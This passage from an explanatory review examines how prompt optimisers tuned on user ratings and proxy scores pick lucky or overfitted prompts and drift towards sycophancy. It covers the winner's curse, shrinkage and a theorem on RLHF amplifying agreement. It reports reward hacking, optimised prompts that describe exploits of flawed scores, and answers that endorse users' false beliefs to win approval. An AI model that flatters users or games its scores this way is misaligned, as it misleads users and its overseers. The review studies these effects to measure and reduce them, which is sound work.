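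GEPA is difficult to use with thumbs-up ratings because it has to score the revised prompt's answers on the same examples, and users have rated only the old answers. A benchmark avoids this problem because it has a rule that can mark any answer. With user ratings, a developer would have to collect new ratings for every candidate prompt or find a way to predict them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding human graders' written explanations to the material used for reflection. This would help produce better revisions but wouldn't score them.

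### A model in place of the graders

Yang, Zheng and Lin (2025), in *PLHF*, offer a way to predict the missing ratings. The name stands for prompt learning with human feedback. People grade a small set of answers once, and an LLM evaluator learns to imitate them. The procedure tunes two prompts in turn:

1. An existing prompt optimiser adjusts the evaluator's prompt until its scores come as close as possible to the human grades.
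2. The same kind of optimiser adjusts the prompt of the model that answers users, with the evaluator supplying the scores.

In the second stage, the developer can generate and score as many new answers as the budget allows without asking people for more grades. The original grades can come from experts or users, and the output is a tuned prompt for the chatbot and a reusable evaluator.

Yang and colleagues argue that an untuned model is a poor substitute for the intended users. In one example, a chatbot tells a joke about a scarecrow who becomes a neurosurgeon. GPT-4o gives it 7 out of 10, while users give it 5 and complain that the connection is unclear. Fitting the evaluator to human grades narrowed such gaps. On a set of customer-service dialogues with satisfaction scores from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5's typical error as an evaluator fell from 1.02 points to about 0.4. On a company's database assistant,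 where experts had labelled 10 good and 20 bad answers, the evaluator's accuracy rose from 53% to between 73% and 80%, depending on the optimiser.

The first stage scores an evaluator by how closely it matches the human grades, so one that reproduces the graders' errors of judgement scores higher than one that corrects them. Suppose the tax firm has 30 rated conversations, and users marked down most of the answers that contained a warning. The evaluator's prompt may gain an instruction to deduct points for unwelcome warnings. The optimiser then applies that preference to thousands of answers that no user has seen. An evaluator fitted to accountants' grades would copy the accountants' views instead, so who does the grading matters more than how many grades the method saves.

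The evaluation of PLHF has a similar weakness. The original graders of the public datasets were not available to grade the new answers, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o with a tuned prompt as a "pseudo-human judge". By this judge's scores, PLHF raised satisfaction on the customer-service dialogues by 7 to 9%, compared with 1 to 5% when an untuned GPT-4o acted as the evaluator. But if the original graders were biased, a judge that imitates them well will have the same bias and give higher scores to answers that cater to it. The database test, in which accuracy rose from 74% to about 88%, is better evidence because the company's experts graded the final answers themselves.

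### One number per prompt

A developer who tunes on overall satisfaction or retention has only a total score for each prompt, without votes or scored conversations. ReElicit, an optimiser built by Lin, Letham and colleagues at Meta, receives only a description of the task and a list of the prompts tried so far with their total scores. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best setting when each trial takes a lot of time or money. These methods fit a statistical model to the trials so far, use it to predict the scores of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and choose the next trial on that basis.

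Such methods work best when a few numbers describe each setting, whereas a prompt is free text. ReElicit therefore has a language model invent the numbers:

1. The model looks at the prompts and their scores and proposes a few features that might explain the differences, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer's format or how it handles uncertainty.
2. It rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature. It does not see the scores at this step, so it cannot simply give high ratings to prompts that did well.
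3. ReElicit generates several feature sets and keeps the one that best predicts the scores of prompts left out of the fit.
4. The statistical model, called a Gaussian process, finds combinations of feature values that look promising or are still poorly explored.
5. The language model writes prompts to match those values, checks how far off they are, and revises them.
6. The developer tests the new prompts, and the process starts again with the longer list.

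For the tax assistant, the features might be warmth, length and readiness to warn. If satisfaction is highest for warm prompts with few warnings, the optimiser will move towards a target such as warmth 1.0 and readiness to warn 0.0, even if it is given no conversations.

Lin, Letham and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the result can fall short. Let f(x) be the measured score of prompt x, and x* the prompt with the highest score. For the prompt that the search arrives at,

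f(x*) − f(x) ≤ δ + 2BLη

Here δ is how far the search stopped from the best point in the feature space, η is how badly the features misrepresent the prompts, and B and L limit how sharply the score can change as the features change. Better features give a tighter bound. The bound concerns only f, so if f is user satisfaction, it guarantees a prompt nearly as satisfying as the best one, regardless of what makes it satisfying.

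ReElicit was best or statistically tied for best on all ten test tasks, with 30 prompt evaluations per run in six batches of five. In head-to-head comparisons, it matched or beat its four competitors 81% of the time on average.

### Logged clicks

Some developers would rather use the clicks they already have than run new experiments on users. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn from a log of those clicks. Each entry contains the user's details, the request, the prompt the system used, the text it produced, and whether the user clicked. The method produces a rule for choosing a prompt for each user and request, rather than one prompt for everyone.

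A log shows how users reacted to the prompts they got, but not how they would have reacted to others. The standard correction reweights the entries. If the old system chose a prompt 10% of the time and the new rule would choose it 40% of the time, each click logged for that prompt counts four times. With a thousand prompts, some weights become so large that a few lucky clicks dominate the result. Kiyohara and colleagues reduce this problem by sharing evidence between prompts that lead to similar text. In a synthetic test with 1,000 prompts, their method did better with 500 log entries than its competitors with 8,000.

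They prefer prompts to weight training partly for safety, because in their view changing only the prompt carries no risk of removing the underlying model's safety properties. This is hard to accept for sycophancy, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that changing the system prompt alone sharply cut sycophancy rates. An edit in the opposite direction could presumably raise them again.

### What stood in for users in the tests

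Each of these methods is meant for feedback from people, or could be used with it. Their tests mostly used something else.

| Method | What the optimiser receives | Source of the feedback in tests |
|---|---|---|
| APOHF (Lin, Dai and colleagues) | which of two answers won | choices simulated from accuracy, image similarity or a reward model |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer (Wu and colleagues) | which of two answers won | an LLM judge, with known answers for the final check |
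| Logged clicks (Kiyohara and colleagues) | users, requests, prompts, texts and clicks | an artificial formula, and a simulator trained on film ratings |
| ReElicit (Lin, Letham and colleagues) | one total per prompt | benchmark accuracy |
| GEPA (Agrawal and colleagues) | transcripts, scores and remarks | six benchmarks with automatic scoring |
| PLHF (Yang and colleagues) | a few human grades, then an evaluator's scores | existing human grades and a few expert labels |

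In APOHF's instruction-writing experiments, the hidden score was accuracy, which made the simulated users very noisy but fair. A prompt that got everything right would beat one that got everything wrong only 73% of the time, and a prompt that was ten percentage points more accurate than another would win about 52% of the time. The optimiser coped with this noise, which is good evidence that it can handle random error.

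Lin, Dai and colleagues also varied the noise by multiplying all the scores by a positive constant. Smaller scores bring every choice closer to a coin toss, and at the highest noise level all the methods did about equally badly. But this scaling never changes which prompt is best, so no setting in the experiment represented a bias towards agreement, which can change it. The synthetic test by Kiyohara and colleagues has the same limit, because the random noise they added was as likely to raise a reward as to lower it.

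ReElicit's experiments test even less of what happens with users. The target model answered a fixed set of questions and always chose its most likely next word, so a second run of the same prompt should have given essentially the same score, whereas a live A/B test would give a different number each time. Lin, Letham and colleagues say that benchmark accuracy is only a proxy for goals such as satisfaction and retention, and they warn that an optimiser may over-optimise a poorly specified metric.

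An experiment can detect harm from biased approval only if it measures both the score that the optimiser raises and, separately, whether the answers are right. The benchmark tests of APOHF and ReElicit use the same number for both, so they could not have revealed any reward hacking.

*Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) uses Thompson sampling to choose among 11 standard techniques for improving a prompt, such as assigning the model an expert role or appealing to its emotions, plus the option of changing nothing. A technique is rewarded when the new prompt scores higher than the prompts it came from. The score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, so an appeal to emotion is rewarded only if it improves accuracy.

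Two of the tests come closer to measuring human approval. In one APOHF experiment, the hidden score came from a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. When asked what there is to do in Atlantic City, the chatbot first gave a paragraph listing casinos, beaches and shops, which scored 82. After 20 rounds, the winning answer covered much the same attractions in a more detailed numbered list, which scored 180. Lin, Dai and colleagues regard this answer as well organised and in line with human preferences, and a visitor may well agree. However, the experiment did not check accuracy separately, so a better-looking answer that was wrong would have raised the score in the same way.

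The film experiment by Kiyohara and colleagues used a simulator based on ten million real ratings of films, although the optimiser was choosing prompts for descriptions of films. The simulator estimates how well a description suits a user's taste, and the method improved on its competitors fivefold on average. In real use, a description that oversells a film could win clicks and then disappoint viewers. The simulator has no data on that disappointment, because no users read the descriptions and then watched the films.

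Nie and colleagues found at Meta that thumbs-up clicks cluster around the pleasantries at the end of a chat. Real clicks would bring in patterns like this, which none of these simulations include.

### What the optimiser can infer about users

All of these methods would keep a flattering prompt that users rated highly. They differ in how easily they would come up with one.

APOHF has the least opportunity to drift towards sycophancy because it chooses from a pool of prompts that ChatGPT wrote before the first vote. A flattering prompt can win only if the pool happens to contain one. The optimiser by Wu and colleagues can drift further because it writes variations of the current leader. If a slightly supportive prompt is ahead, the next variation may be more supportive, even if the model writing it is not given the reason the leader won. *PrefPO* (2026) does provide a reason, by giving the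 rewriting model the losing prompt and written feedback from the comparison.

ReElicit can detect that warmer prompts score higher by comparing the wording of 25 prompts with their scores. It has no access to the conversations, so it cannot identify which users were pleased or what they had asked. Because its features have names, a developer can see that the optimiser's target is maximum warmth and no warnings, and question that target before the next test.

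GEPA uses the most detailed information. In the version that Biddulph and Carroll describe, the optimising model reads the system prompt along with each user's message, the answer and its score, then assesses which instructions work and which need changing. If it sees eight tax conversations, and the three with low scores all contain a warning about a planned deduction, a capable language model will detect the connection and can write an instruction to avoid such warnings. It could also detect that only anxious users objected, and restrict the instruction to them. When Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA deliberately flawed scores, its prompts often described the resulting exploit openly.

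The detail in the transcripts also makes real improvement possible. A model that reads the conversations can find that the assistant keeps answering for the wrong tax year, which it could not learn from a satisfaction total. Withholding the transcripts would make it harder for the model to discover that flattery raises ratings, but it would also hide most of the faults that users are well placed to report. The optimising model, which is instructed to raise the score, has to work out by itself whether users disliked an answer because it was faulty or because it was true but unwelcome.

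### Tests with real people

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test prompt optimisers on live feedback, and none of the methods above optimised for thumbs-up ratings from the public. Zhu and colleagues came closest, running an optimiser on the mental-health chatbot Ash that chose the winning prompts by next-day retention.

In PLHF's database test, real clients supplied the queries, but the company's experts graded the results and could check whether a database command was correct. This is a sensible way to collect feedback, but it provides no evidence about what happens when the graders are users who reward wrong answers that please them. *Promptomatix* (2025) also collects human comments, both on generated training examples and on marked passages of the optimised prompt. The commenters are people working on the prompt, who can see the instruction they are approving.

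One field experiment did let members of the public steer the choice. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) used Thompson sampling to select how a small robot spoke when giving directions in a shopping mall, and compared different signals from passers-by as the reward. The robot had six fixed styles, combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. Because the styles differed only in pace and detail, the robot could not win approval by agreeing with people.

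## Random error: when the winning prompt is only lucky

Even if users never rewarded flattery, a prompt optimiser could still choose the wrong prompt. By chance, some prompts score above their true average rating, and a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring prompt will tend to pick one of these.

### Errors that fall equally on every prompt

Suppose each answer either deserves a thumbs-up or does not. Users mistakenly approve a share f of the bad answers and mistakenly reject a share g of the good ones. If a share q of a prompt's answers are good, its approval rate is

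approval = (1 − g)q + f(1 − q) = f + (1 − f − g)q

If f and g are the same for two prompts, the first f cancels when the developer compares them:

observed gap = (1 − f − g) × true gap

With f = g = 0.2, a prompt with 69% good answers gets 61.4% approval and one with 67% gets 60.2%. The better prompt still leads, but by 1.2 points instead of 2. The order reverses only if f + g is above 1, which would mean that users approve bad answers more often than good ones.

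*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relationship for LLM judges. A developer who knows f and g can calculate q from the approval rate as q = (approval − f) / (1 − f − g). This corrects the level of the score but doesn't restore the lost precision, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges the chance error along with the gap.

Small gaps need a lot of ratings even when users make no mistakes. Suppose the tax firm wants to tell 67% approval from 69%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equal prompts, and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the real one. The number of rated answers it needs for each prompt is

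n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 0.02² ≈ 8,500

If users rate, say, one answer in a hundred, the assistant has to give about 850,000 answers under each prompt. With f = g = 0.2, the smaller gap alone multiplies the number of ratings needed by 1/0.6², or about 2.8. The approval rates are also closer to 50%, where clicks vary most, so each prompt needs roughly 26,000 ratings in total, more than many firms will ever collect.

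### The best of several equal prompts

The winner's curse is the tendency for the best score among several candidates to be partly due to luck. It is easiest to see when the candidates are equally good. If N prompts have the same true approval rate p and each receives n ratings, then each measured rate is p plus a chance error of typical size s = √(p(1−p)/n), as given earlier.

With enough ratings, these errors follow a bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a single error is below z × s. If the errors are independent, all N of them are below that level with probability Φ(z)ᴺ. One prompt has a 16% chance of scoring more than one s too high, but the best of ten has an 82% chance. Averaging over all outcomes gives

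expected best score = p + κs

where κ is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for a single prompt. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give values of about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

The tax firm's supportive prompt scored 74%, the best of four. If all four prompts had a true rate of 70% and 100 ratings each, s would be 4.6 points, and the best score would average 70 + 1.03 × 4.6, or 74.7%, by luck alone. The supportive prompt scored slightly below that average.

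The table shows by how many points the best score overstates the true rate, if all the candidates have a true rate of 70%.

| Candidates | 100 ratings each | 1,000 ratings each | 10,000 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Real candidate prompts differ in quality, and if the differences are large compared with s, the best prompt usually wins. The winner's curse is worst when the candidates are close in quality and the test is small.

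Random error can also make a developer regret a good choice. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) looked back at the candidates from 12 optimisation runs on detecting toxic text in several languages. On the test data, the best candidate in each run appeared to score 0.021 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the one the optimiser had returned. When the researchers picked the best candidate on half of the test data and compared the two on the other half, the difference was −0.001.

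### Estimating how much of a gain is real

Earlier tests can help a developer judge how much of a new gain will last. Suppose the true gains of past rewrites have an average m, called the prior mean, and a typical spread τ (tau) around it. The new rewrite's measured gain has a typical error s. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of its true gain is

estimate = m + b × (measured gain − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

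This is called shrinkage, because it pulls the measured gain towards the prior mean. The factor b is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between rewrites. If the tax firm's past rewrites gained 0.5 points on average with a spread of 2 points, then for a measured gain of four points from 100 ratings per prompt, s is 6.5 points, b is 0.09 and the estimated gain is only 0.8 points. With 2,500 ratings per prompt, b rises to 0.70 and the estimate to 3.0 points.

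Zhu and colleagues applied this correction to their tests on the mental-health chatbot Ash. Across 19 candidate prompts, they estimated an average relative gain in next-day retention of 1.02%, with a spread of 1.88%. The first round's winner had a measured gain of 5.91%, but its error was so large that the corrected estimate was only 1.63%. The fifth round's winner had a smaller measured gain of 5.12%, but its test was more precise, so the corrected estimate was higher, at 2.56%. Over all eight rounds, the correction removed more than half of the measured gain.

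If every candidate has the same number of ratings, shrinkage improves the firm's forecast without changing the candidates' order, although an estimate below zero is a reason to keep the old prompt. The forecast depends on past tests resembling the new one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Meta that adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment and is therefore less sensitive to a badly chosen prior.

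### Stopping early and trying often

The calculations so far assume that the firm decides on the number of ratings in advance and checks the result once. In practice, someone usually watches the results as ratings arrive. The measured gap between two equally good prompts fluctuates, so a firm that stops as soon as the gap looks significant will often stop at a chance peak. Testing at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if the firm checks once, and about 19% of the time if it checks ten times at even intervals. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the rate approaches 100% if the monitoring never ends.

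Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" tests, which require enough evidence at each check to keep the overall risk of a false positive below a chosen level. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing affected people's choices, and checked the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the false-positive rate of the anytime-valid tests stayed below 5%.

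Many optimisers keep the highest-scoring prompt without a significance test. If three rewrites are exactly as good as the old prompt, one of them will still replace it three times out of four. With ten such rewrites, this will happen ten times out of eleven.

### How lucky wins accumulate

An optimiser repeats this choice many times, starting each round from the last winner. Hu and Tang show that a prompt can get steadily worse this way even though every accepted change appears to improve it. Suppose each rewrite is truly 0.5 points worse than the current prompt, and the measured difference has a typical error of 2 points. About 40% of the rewrites will still score higher. After 20 rounds with fresh ratings, the firm will have accepted about eight changes with an average measured gain of 1.4 points. It will have recorded a total improvement of more than 11 points, although true approval has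 fallen by 4.

The same process can make a prompt longer and stranger. A new line with no effect has about an even chance of scoring higher and staying in, whatever it is about, so the tax assistant might end up with a useless rule about vans bought in March. If the optimiser mostly proposes additions, such lines pile up. In the system by Zhu and colleagues, for example, the model that writes new prompts is instructed to keep all existing rules, although it is also told to avoid bloat.

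*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this with small Qwen2.5 models that solved school maths problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the prompt, and the loop kept the edit if the score rose on a fixed set of 40 problems. Although no large improvement was available, the loop accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72 to 100% of these edits did not improve the score, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

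That decline may not be typical, since the experiment had only three runs per model. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in exploratory runs, but not in the larger study they had planned in advance. In that study, loops that sorted bank customers' queries raised their own scores by 12.5 points on 16 test queries, but accuracy on 600 unseen queries changed by −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Tuning on random error therefore seems more likely to waste effort than to ruin a prompt.

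However, these loops reused the same test items in every round, so a prompt that won by luck kept its inflated score. This may have made it harder for the next rewrite to replace it. A live service collects new ratings each time, so a lucky prompt is unlikely to keep its inflated score. That is closer to the situation in which Hu and Tang predict a decline.

### Overfitting to small samples

Prompt optimisers often compare prompts on small samples. In experiments by Ashizawa and colleagues, the search kept ten prompts at a time for 50 rounds and compared them on 50 questions, though the reported accuracy came from other questions. A prompt has overfitted when its advantage on such a sample does not carry over to new cases. The benchmark studies below mostly use questions with known answers, so a preference for flattery cannot explain why the gains disappear.

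Hu and Tang ran GEPA, the optimiser that revises prompts by reading transcripts, and let it choose the final prompt using only 16 questions. The table compares the gain on those questions with the gain on 600 questions that the search never used.

| Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' queries | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
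| School maths problems | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 questions for choosing the prompt, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. But GEPA's final prompts were about as good with 16 questions. When Hu and Tang gave it a larger budget on the first task, the held-out gain was 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256. A small sample makes each comparison noisier but uses less of the budget, so GEPA could try far more prompts. MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches a fixed pool of instructions, did benefit from more questions, gaining 11.4 points on that task instead of 5.8. Small samples therefore reliably distort the reported gain but only sometimes lead to a worse prompt.

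A gain is hard to judge without knowing how many versions were tested to find it. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of written advice for the model. Both methods showed gains of 6.0 points on a set of maths problems. SkillOpt had tested 20 versions on 50 problems. In a simulation where no version was truly better, the best one typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. On new problems, SkillOpt's gain shrank to 0.4 points. GEPA had compared only three versions on 100 problems, where luck would typically produce a gain of 1.9 points, and its gain on new problems was 4.4 points.

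In other studies, the shortfall on new examples ranges from mild to severe. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones, about two thirds as much. *MAGE* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts, tuned on 30 examples, scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. That test had only 50 questions, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone.

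### Longer prompts

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) give an example of an overfitted prompt. They used GEPA to tune the two system prompts of an AI research assistant, with LLM judges scoring its citations. The score rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the winner, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. One prompt grew from 679 words to 2,536, and nearly half of the two prompts' combined text was a list of answers to the training questions.

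Lumer and colleagues attribute the missing gain to choosing a winner on a few tasks with a noisy judge. They ruled out the obvious explanation, that the assistant had memorised the answers, because the new prompts gained only 0.090 on the exact questions in the list, about as much as on unfamiliar topics. The list of answers did not help, but it came with some useful rules, such as checking that a cited page supports the claim.

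A long prompt can be a warning sign of overfitting, but length is a poor measure of it. In benchmark tests by Zhu and colleagues, their optimiser's prompt for labelling financial terms grew to about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That prompt scored highest on the training examples but slightly lower on new ones than a simpler search whose prompts levelled off near 3,000 tokens. On another task, the same optimiser produced the shortest prompts of the three methods compared. *CAPO* (2025) also found that prompt length varied between optimisers. With one Llama model, PromptWizard's prompts were about 23 times as long as the starting prompts, while EvoPrompt's were slightly shorter than the starting prompts.

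Limiting prompt length does not reliably solve the problem either. When *ESPO* (2026) capped the length of GEPA's prompts, accuracy at classifying tweets rose from 68.6% to 71.0%, but accuracy on questions that require combining several facts fell from 44.0% to 39.8% because the cap removed useful rules along with useless ones.

### The condition behind the formula

More ratings, fewer candidates and a fixed stopping point all reduce the role of luck, but they lead to the better prompt only if f and g are the same for every prompt in the comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge-invariance" for the equivalent assumption that an LLM judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model it is grading. For user ratings, the assumption fails in practice, because users approve more wrong answers when a prompt makes those answers more agreeable.

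## Systematic error: how approval becomes pressure to agree

Suppose the tax firm compares two prompts that differ only in how they treat users' mistakes. In 30 of every 100 questions, the user has a false belief, for example that she can deduct a holiday. Prompt A tells the model to correct such beliefs, and prompt B tells it to go along with them. On the other 70 questions, the prompts do equally well.

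| Questions | A: accurate | A: approved | B: accurate | B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with a false belief | 90% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 70 others | 90% | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| All 100 | 90% | 67.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

Prompt B's approval rating is 9 points higher than prompt A's, but its accuracy is 21 points lower. Collecting more ratings makes A less likely to come out ahead. With 100 ratings per prompt, A would still lead by chance about 8% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never would.

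The share of questions that contain a false belief changes the size of B's lead in approval and its deficit in accuracy, but not their direction. If only one question in 100 contained a false belief, B would lead by 0.3 points of approval and trail by 0.7 points of accuracy. Even 10,000 ratings per prompt would be too few to reliably distinguish a lead that small from chance. If 30 in 100 did, A could win on approval only if users approved its answers to the other 70 questions about 13 points more often than B's.

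The numbers are made up, but the earlier experiments in which people preferred agreeing chatbots make a gap of this kind plausible.

### A formula for the best of several prompts

An optimiser usually compares more than two prompts, and these differ in quality and agreement at the same time. A simple model separates the two influences. Let each candidate prompt have a true quality q and a level of agreement a, meaning how readily its answers side with the user. Its measured score is

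s = q + λa + noise

Here λ (lambda) is the approval users give for each unit of agreement, on top of what they give for quality. The noise is the chance error from the previous section and is independent of q and a.

Suppose that all three vary across the candidates in bell curves. If a prompt scores above average by some amount, its agreement is then above average by Cov(a, s) / Var(s) times that amount, on average. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and the variance, Var, is the square of the typical spread, SD. The best of N candidates scores m_N × SD(s) above average, where m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve (the κ of the previous section). Multiplying the two gives the expected change compared with picking a candidate at random:

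change in agreement = m_N × Cov(a, s) / SD(s)

change in quality = m_N × Cov(q, s) / SD(s)

For example, let quality, agreement and noise each have a spread of 1, let quality and agreement be independent, and let λ be 0.5. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so its spread is 1.5. For ten candidates, m_N is about 1.54, so selection raises quality by 1.03 and, as a side effect, agreement by 0.51. If the firm collected so many ratings that the noise became negligible, quality would rise by 1.38 and agreement by 0.69.

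Quality falls when its covariance with the score is negative, that is, when

Var(q) + λ Cov(a, q) < 0

This requires that more agreeable candidates tend to be worse and that users reward agreement enough to outweigh the loss in quality. All spreads are 1 and N is 10 throughout the table.

| Reward for agreement (λ) | Correlation of quality and agreement | Change in quality | Change in agreement |
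|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.03 | +0.51 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.16 | +0.93 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | +1.02 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.87 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.16 | +1.28 |

Users' preference for agreement is not enough on its own to cause drift towards sycophancy. With λ at 0.2 and a correlation of −0.5 between quality and agreeableness, the winning prompt is less agreeable than average, because users also reward quality and the better prompts tend to agree less.

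The spreads of a and q matter as much as λ. If agreeableness and quality have a negative correlation of size ρ, quality falls when λ × ρ × SD(a) exceeds SD(q). This is most likely when candidates differ a lot in agreeableness and little in quality. That may happen late in tuning, once early rounds have fixed the obvious faults and the remaining rewrites mostly change the tone.

### The amplification theorem

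*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a related result for weight training without assuming bell curves. For one user message that contains a false belief, a share p of the untrained model's answers agree with the user and the rest correct her. A reward model trained on people's comparisons gives each answer a reward r. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation.

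Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and let Z be the average of e^(βr) over all the model's answers. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / Z

where w₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and w₀ the average over correcting ones. Agreement rises exactly when w₁ is larger than w₀. If optimisation is weak, this comes down to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

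Suppose 30% of answers agree, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, every correcting answer has 0, and β is 1. Then w₁ is 2.72, w₀ is 1, and the agreeing share rises from 30% to 54%. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that always corrects a given mistake, or always accepts it, does not change.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which the system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The share of agreeing answers changes by

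N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of possible answers whose reward is no higher than that of the answer in question. An answer that outranks a share U of the others beats N − 1 random rivals with probability U^(N−1). If every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, the best of four agrees 76% of the time, up from 30%.

The bias comes from the people who compare answers, and only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can reveal it. For each such pair, the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer are 0 if they are evenly split and positive if they usually prefer it. Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model's formula fits people's choices, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. If the formula fits poorly, the two averages can have opposite signs, unless the bias is large compared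 with the error of fit.

The average log-odds can also favour the behaviour that wins fewer comparisons. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09 because it loses so heavily in the remaining tenth. A reward model would then slightly favour correction.

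To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or, after the model's answer, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30 to 40% of the questions, and correcting answers usually did on the rest. When they then applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers, agreement rose with N on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell where correcting answers had.

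The second result is good evidence that the reward gap can predict the direction of change. It is weaker evidence about people, since the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to make the selection. The 30 to 40% figure may also partly reflect style. The agreeing and correcting answers came from two different system prompts, and the researchers did not control for length or how encouraging the answers sounded.

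### From choosing answers to choosing prompts

The best-of-N result applies to prompts almost unchanged, because its proof requires only independent draws from one pool, no ties, and a rule that keeps the highest scorer. When the draws are candidate prompts, A is the share of a prompt's answers that endorse a false belief, and r is the prompt's measured approval rate, which includes luck. The formula then gives the expected change in that share, whether or not the scores follow bell curves.

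The formula assumes that candidates are independent, but many optimisers write new candidates from the last winner, so it applies to each round's pool separately. It also doesn't account for optimisers such as GEPA that read the scored answers, and so may propose more agreeable prompts than random rewriting would.

The result for weight training applies less well to tuning system prompts. Training can make a model more likely to agree in response to one kind of message and less likely in response to another. A prompt optimiser picks one system prompt for all users and scores it by averaging over all their questions. If users rate agreement lower on most questions and higher on a few, a generally more agreeable prompt may score worse than a less agreeable one. This difference between training and prompt tuning shrinks as prompts get longer, because a detailed prompt can contain conditional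 rules, such as correcting a user's dates but not her plans.

The step from comparisons to rewards changes too. In the example where agreement wins 54% of comparisons, a reward model that scores individual answers gives weight to the comparisons that agreement loses by a wide margin. An optimiser that only counts how often one prompt's answers beat another's does not account for margins, so it would keep the agreeable prompt. Thumbs-up ratings involve no comparisons, so any bias enters the approval rate directly.

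Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but do not test, that people favour an answer because it matches their own belief. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. Reward models often learn from paid annotators who judge other people's conversations, whereas a chatbot's users nearly always rate their own. If the conjecture is right, users' ratings put more pressure on a prompt to agree than annotators' ratings do.

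### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out how to change the reward so that training does not increase agreement with false beliefs. Many penalties would achieve this, but most would also undo other things that training had improved. They look for the trained model that stays as close as possible to the ordinary result while agreeing no more often than the model did before training. There is exactly one, and training produces it if the reward for each agreeing answer to a false belief falls by

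max(0, (1/β) × log(w₁ / w₀))

In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 54%, the penalty is 1, which gives agreeing and correcting answers the same reward and keeps agreement at 30%. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero. Calculating a separate penalty for every message would take too much computation, so they also derive a version with one penalty for all messages with false beliefs. This version keeps agreement from rising on average, but not necessarily for each message.

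They did not train a model with the proposed penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. The pair trained a probe, a small classifier, to detect sycophancy and subtracted its score from the reward. Picking the answer with the highest adjusted reward out of N reduced sycophancy. This supports the general approach, but not the claim that the proposed penalty sacrifices less than others.

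The same idea works when choosing prompts. Suppose that in the two-prompt example, every wrong answer to a false belief endorses it. Prompt A then endorses 3 false beliefs per 100 questions, and prompt B endorses 24. The firm could subtract a fixed number of approval points for each endorsement. The prompts tie if the penalty is about 0.43 points, and A wins if it is larger.

However, the firm needs to know which users are mistaken. If it penalised all agreement, it would also penalise correctly telling a user that she can deduct her train fare. It also needs a detector that catches implicit agreement, such as an answer that helps with the planned deduction without mentioning the rule against it. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its mistakes.

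### When more searching makes things worse

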